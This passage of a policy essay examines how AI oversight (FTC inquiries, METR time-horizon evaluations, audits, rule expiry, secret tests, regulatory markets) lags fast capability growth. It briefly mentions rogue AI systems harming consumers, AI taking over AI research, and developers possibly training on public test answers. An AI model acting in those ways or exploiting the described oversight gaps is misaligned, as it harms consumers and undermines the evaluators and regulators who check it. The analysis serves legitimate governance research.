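### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC has powers that METR and CAISI lack. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies (CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). A person familiar with the inquiry said it would examine unfair and deceptive practices and probably the harm that rogue AI systems do to consumers (The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*). In October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas covering safety incidents, safeguards and marketing materials (Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*).

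The inquiry reportedly extends to METR. NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* cites a Reuters report that the FTC was expected to examine the group, while Inc. Russia cites a Wall Street Journal report that the agency would ask METR for information. Agencies often request documents from witnesses they don't suspect of anything, so a request for information would not necessarily mean that the FTC was examining METR itself. The FTC's public confirmation concerned the companies, and neither report accuses METR of breaking the law.

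METR is an obvious source of information for the FTC because it has seen internal evidence from several developers and knows how to interpret it. But a reviewer can't promise a developer complete confidentiality if an agency can demand its files, so developers that invite reviews voluntarily may share less. A legal duty to give reviewers access, like the one in Illinois, would make it harder for developers to hold back information.

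The FTC can also require independent review through a settlement, though how well the review works depends on the terms. In 2012 it settled a privacy case against Facebook, which had to have an outside assessor review its privacy controls every two years for 20 years. The accounting firm PwC reported in 2017 that the controls were working effectively. Facebook had known since 2015 that an app developer had passed users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, but the public didn't learn the full extent until 2018. In a new settlement in 2019, Facebook paid $5 billion, and the FTC gained the power to approve and remove the assessor. The assessor also had to gather its own evidence instead of relying mainly on what Facebook's managers said.

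## Keeping review up to date with the technology

Illinois enacted its audit law in July 2026, but developers won't need their first audits until 2028. By then they will be training different models. Rules can stop fitting the technology. For example, a limit on what a chatbot may say doesn't restrict what an agent does while working unattended for a week. Tests can stop measuring what they should, often because every new model passes them. Reviewers can also fall behind, since someone who left a developer two years ago may not know how it trains models now. Passing rules faster helps keep the rules current, but not the tests or the reviewers' knowledge.

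### How much changes between two audits

The evaluator METR tracks progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

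At that pace, there are about 3.3 doublings a year (12 ÷ 3.6), or roughly a tenfold increase. If a developer passes its yearly audit with a model that can do a day's work unaided, its models could be doing ten days' work unaided by the next audit. The FRONTIER Act's six-monthly assessments would leave time for about 1.7 doublings, or roughly a threefold increase.

A model that can complete tasks ten times longer isn't necessarily ten times as dangerous, and some rules, such as requiring a named person to approve every release, work regardless of what the model can do. But a rule that assumes an employee will read everything an agent did that day may fail within months.

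The trend is fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated it to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less certain, and one plausible error could make them 2.3 times too high or too low.

Critics doubt that the trend describes real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at the tasks that AI companies' researchers give to their models. Models reached 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while estimates derived from METR's data at the same success rate were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also found that task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the METR trend would predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), however, reports that success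 on tasks that take a person two to four hours doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October.

Reviewers should choose a measure that suits the danger. For hacking, METR's checkable tasks are a reasonable guide, because a hacker's agent either gets into a system or doesn't, and the hacker can run it again if it fails. For the danger that AI takes over AI research, OpenAI's messier tasks are closer to the actual work.

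### How long it takes to make a rule

The SEC normally has 45 days to decide on a rule that a self-regulatory organization such as FINRA has filed, and can extend this to 90 days, according to a notice on GovInfo, the government's document service. If the SEC opens formal proceedings, it can take up to 240 days.

Grid standards can take far longer. In October 2023, FERC issued Order No. 901, which told NERC to write standards for solar farms, wind farms and batteries, some of which had unexpectedly cut output during grid faults. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) shows that FERC was still dealing with one group of these standards in February 2026, 28 months later. NERC's procedures weren't the only cause, because FERC had spread the deadlines over about three years. NERC can also move quickly, as it did when it wrote its physical security standard within 90 days.

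In May 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write technical standards for the AI Act by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems that the standards were meant to support.

The table applies METR's current doubling time to each of these periods.

| Procedure | Duration | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
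| SEC decision, normal limit | 45 days | 0.4 | 1.3 times |
| SEC decision, extended limit | 90 days | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| SEC decision after formal proceedings | Up to 240 days | 2.2 | 4.6 times |
| Yearly audit | 12 months | 3.3 | 10 times |
| EU standards, time first allowed | 23 months | 6.4 | 84 times |
| Grid standards, order to February 2026 notice | 28 months | 7.8 | 220 times |

The bottom two rows are illustrations rather than a historical record, because progress was slower in 2023 and nobody knows whether the present pace will last. The SEC's time limits also don't count the months an SRO spends drafting a rule before filing it.

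### Rules that last longer or change sooner

One remedy is to write rules that specify an outcome. For example, a rule could require developers to show that a model gives a novice no significant help in making a biological weapon, rather than require them to run a particular set of 200 questions about viruses. Developers and reviewers could then adopt better tests without changing the rule. But reviewers, rather than the people who write the rule, would have to decide what evidence is sufficient, so this approach works badly if reviewers lack skill or depend on the developer.

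Lawmakers can also give a rule an expiry date, which forces its authors to review it. A rule that lapses after a year would face review once every 3.3 doublings. A five-year expiry, the term for voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act, would be far too long. Busy reviewers might renew every rule without reading it, or a safeguard might lapse because its authors couldn't agree on a replacement. A developer that disliked the rule would only have to block agreement until the date passed. Congress could prevent this by keeping the old rule in force until a new one replaced it, but then there would be less pressure to meet the deadline.

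In Mark Thomas's design, the supervisor writes the rule itself if the industry has not done so by a deadline. This makes stalling less attractive, provided that the industry expects the supervisor to act and fears what it would write. A supervisor with few AI experts might write a poor rule, and one with political reasons for inaction might let the deadline pass.

### When silence counts as approval

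A supervisor can save time by letting rules take effect before examining them. Minor SRO rule changes already take effect this way, and the SEC can temporarily suspend them within 60 days of filing (Federal Register, 2021).

This works for changes that are easy to reverse. The notice concerned fees for market data, and an exchange that overcharges can pay the money back. But suppose an AI body relaxed its test for biological danger and a developer released an open model the next day. Even if the supervisor suspended the new test a month later, thousands of people might already have downloaded the model.

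The SEC is supposed to decide on ordinary rule changes before they take effect, but the law treats a change as approved if the SEC misses its deadline. This happened on a large scale during the government shutdown of autumn 2025, when few of the SEC's staff were working. On 18 November the SEC issued a notice listing rule changes from 14 SROs that now counted as approved, according to Learn Laws' *SEC Deems Approved Rule Changes from Multiple Exchanges on Colocation Services* (2025). They included changes to rules on options on commodity funds and on placing traders' computers near an exchange's own.

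The deadline protects an industry from an agency that never answers, but it also lets a rule take effect without any official deciding that it is a good one. Title insurers lost their antitrust immunity in *Ticor* for this reason. That case concerned state supervision, and Congress can set different terms for a federal agency. Still, if an AI rule took effect because the agency did not respond, opponents could also object that a private body, not the government, had made it.

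Fast-moving technology makes this conflict worse. If an AI body had ten technical rules and revised each one every 3.6 months, its supervisor would receive about 33 filings a year. More frequent updates would leave officials less time to read each change, so more changes would pass unread.

Congress could instead treat silence as rejection. Then nothing would take effect without a decision, but a slow supervisor would keep outdated rules in place. A compromise would let stricter rules take effect at once and make looser ones wait for written approval. But some changes don't fit either category. A new test might be harder for open models and easier for closed ones, and the companies that wrote it would call it stricter to avoid waiting for approval.

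### Tests that every model passes

METR's tests show how quickly a measure stops being useful. The tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so it added longer ones. By March, the best models passed most of the enlarged set, which made it nearly useless for measuring them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but that the true figure could have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours.

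That range is a serious problem for thresholds based on capability. Illinois decides which models to cover partly by the computing power used in training. That threshold is easy to check, but it becomes outdated as developers learn to get the same ability from less computing. A capability threshold would avoid this problem, but if a law had required stricter review above 20 hours, nobody could have said whether Opus 4.6 was covered. Its developer and a cautious regulator could have made equally good arguments for opposite answers. A regulator would also need test results for each model to know whether the threshold applied. A law could use computing power to decide which models need testing and capability to decide what happens next, although a small, cheap model with a dangerous skill might still go untested.

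Harder tests are expensive because evaluators have to pay skilled people to do each task to find out how long it takes. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost for 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Having two people attempt each task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million, not including the cost of designing the tasks. At METR's doubling time, models would go from a horizon of 27 hours to one of 32 hours in less than a month. If task lengths had to grow as fast as models' horizons, the cost would rise tenfold in a year. A 320-hour task would also take a person eight weeks, and the models would have improved again before that person finished.

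Evaluators can keep a test useful for longer by replacing questions regularly and by keeping the test secret, so that developers can't train a model on the answers. About 15% of METR's tasks were public in March 2026, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Excluding those tasks made little difference to most models' time horizons but cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%. METR thought the model's high scores on the public tasks were probably legitimate, but the drop still shows how much a result can depend on which tasks an evaluator chooses.

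A secret test also has drawbacks. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can record the questions as they arrive, so a question may be secret only once. Replacing the questions makes this year's score hard to compare with last year's. A company that fails can't easily argue that the test was unfair if it isn't allowed to see the questions, but a supervisor could let an independent scientist inspect them on the company's behalf.

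### Reviewers who keep up

Even specialists misjudge the pace. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March Cotra thought that was much too low. METR's November figure was 27 hours, close to the original guess, but METR had changed its tasks in between, so it is hard to judge the forecast.

Continuous access is the most direct way for reviewers to keep their knowledge current, because they may see a new training method in use before the company describes it. Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff access much like an employee's, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Four researchers had earlier spent 11 weeks at the company for METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up its research. At the current pace, the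 time horizon grows by about 60% in 11 weeks, so even a review that short describes technology the company has since improved.

Access of this kind makes it harder for a reviewer to stay independent. Anthropic offered one co-author of the assessment a job during the project, and the co-author declined. METR has since changed its policy to require anyone in that position to step aside. Mother Jones notes that the arrangement still falls far short of the standards for bank examiners, whom Anthropic has used as a comparison.

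There are also too few reviewers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the organization may skip some releases because of its limited capacity. AI could eventually do part of the work, but it can't yet design new evaluations, which is one of the most important parts. When METR asked models to try, its staff judged none of the resulting evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For now, models are improving faster at the tasks reviewers must test than at helping to design the tests.

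### Gavoor's case for self-regulation

The law professor Aram Gavoor thinks the remedy is to rely less on statutes and agencies. City Journal quotes him as saying that "regulatory text ages faster than the technology it purports to discipline". Congress is slow and divided. Recent Supreme Court decisions have made it easier for companies to challenge an agency's rules, and each new president may change course. In *Governing AI Without Agencies*, Gavoor argues that industry bodies will therefore do much of the work of governing AI in the near future.

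Gavoor's options range from voluntary codes to a body that writes an enforceable rulebook, audits its members and punishes them by withdrawing membership, certification or access to a market. The government would support this body from outside, for instance by tying its own purchases to the body's benchmarks. Congress could later write successful rules into law and override conflicting state laws. Gavoor treats antitrust law as the main limit on what such bodies can do, and wants them to have open procedures, fair hearings and careful limits on the information members share.

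Recent events give him some support. The companies that signed the White House Accord gave themselves about four months to agree on minimum standards for internal controls. Illinois allowed about 18 months between passing its law and the start of audits, long enough for the time horizon to double five times, a 32-fold rise. But a short deadline is easier to meet if the standard requires little.

NERC is the best evidence against him, because it has an enforceable rulebook and has struggled for years with how slowly it develops standards. NERC (2025) set up a task force to overhaul that process and conceded in a filing that its previous reforms had sped it up only modestly. The new proposals include setting priorities twice a year, simplifying voting and creating a fast route for urgent projects, according to MRO's *NERC's MSPP initiative moves from recommendation to implementation* (2026).

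NERC is slow partly because it gives notice, takes comments and balances the interests of its members. Gavoor wants similar protections, and without them an AI body would be more exposed to antitrust suits and less fair to small competitors. A private body can be fast if it skips these protections, but may not be much faster than an agency if it adopts them. It would still have an advantage if it could hire better engineers.

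### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed using competition to produce better methods of regulation. A government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of dangerous failures, and licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits. Every AI company must buy the services of one of them. The regulator decides how to achieve the outcome, perhaps with new monitoring hardware or risk assessment tools, and the government checks whether it succeeds.

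Suppose one private regulator needs three months to examine a model and a competitor learns to do it equally well in three weeks. Developers will switch to the faster one, and the others will have to improve. An ordinary government agency faces no such pressure. The licensed verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act resemble these private regulators.

The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator instead of the most efficient one, just as customers of credit rating agencies had reason to choose lenient agencies before 2008. The government can revoke a lenient regulator's licence, but to recognise leniency it needs some of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

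### What keeps a private regulator vigilant

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, used game theory to study how a government should pay such regulators. In their model, a regulator first decides whether to spend 1 unit on good detection tools. In the main example, a regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time if it has these tools and never if it doesn't. Companies see the regulator's decision and then choose whether to be safe. An unsafe company develops AI faster but risks a disaster, and if caught, it must slow to half the speed of a safe company.

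The government might pay a bounty for every unsafe company a regulator catches. Or it might pay every regulator and take the money back from those that missed an unsafe company, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive. Set either payment at 1.2 units and suppose that companies behave well only when the regulator is careful. The regulator then earns:

| | Careful regulator | Careless regulator |
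|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant incentive | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a careful regulator deters companies from misbehaving, so it catches nobody and loses what it spent on its tools. Raising the bounty doesn't help, because there is still nobody to catch. Under the vigilant incentive, the careful regulator keeps its 1.2 units and makes a small profit, while the careless one has to return the money.

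The payment must exceed 1 ÷ (1 − *p*²), where *p* is a careless regulator's chance of catching an unsafe company. If *p* is zero, any payment above 1 is enough. If careless regulators catch half of unsafe companies by luck, they will more often keep money they didn't earn, so the payment must exceed 1.33.

Even the vigilant incentive fails if companies are reckless whatever the regulator does. A careful regulator then fails to catch so many reckless companies that it expects to lose 0.57 units, so it stops investing. The government would have to pay about 2.8 units to prevent this. Bova and colleagues advise against very generous payments in most cases, because regulators would also slow companies down when society would gain more from speed.

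Bova and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about direct government regulation. With the same detection rate, a government regulator deterred unsafe behaviour more reliably than private regulators did. But it also restrained companies when the risks were low, which did society a lot of harm in the model. Private regulators did less of this because they stopped inspecting when it wasn't profitable. When Bova and colleagues added large harms to people outside the companies, overregulation stopped being an important concern, so the case against a government regulator is weakest for biological weapons and other catastrophes.

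The model has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, and both learn by copying whoever does best. Frontier AI has far fewer of both, so they could collude more easily. Private regulators might also refuse work in which one missed fault could ruin them. The vigilant incentive depends on the government finding the unsafe companies that a regulator missed, so the government needs its own inspectors.

The detection rate is also fixed in the model, while the tests that evaluators use on real AI systems keep becoming less effective. If a careful regulator's chance of catching an unsafe company fell from 60% to 20%, companies might decide that recklessness was worth the risk, and the regulator would lose its reason to invest. Bova and colleagues suggest that the government estimate the rate from regulators' past performance, but they acknowledge that the government might learn the rate too late to change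 course.
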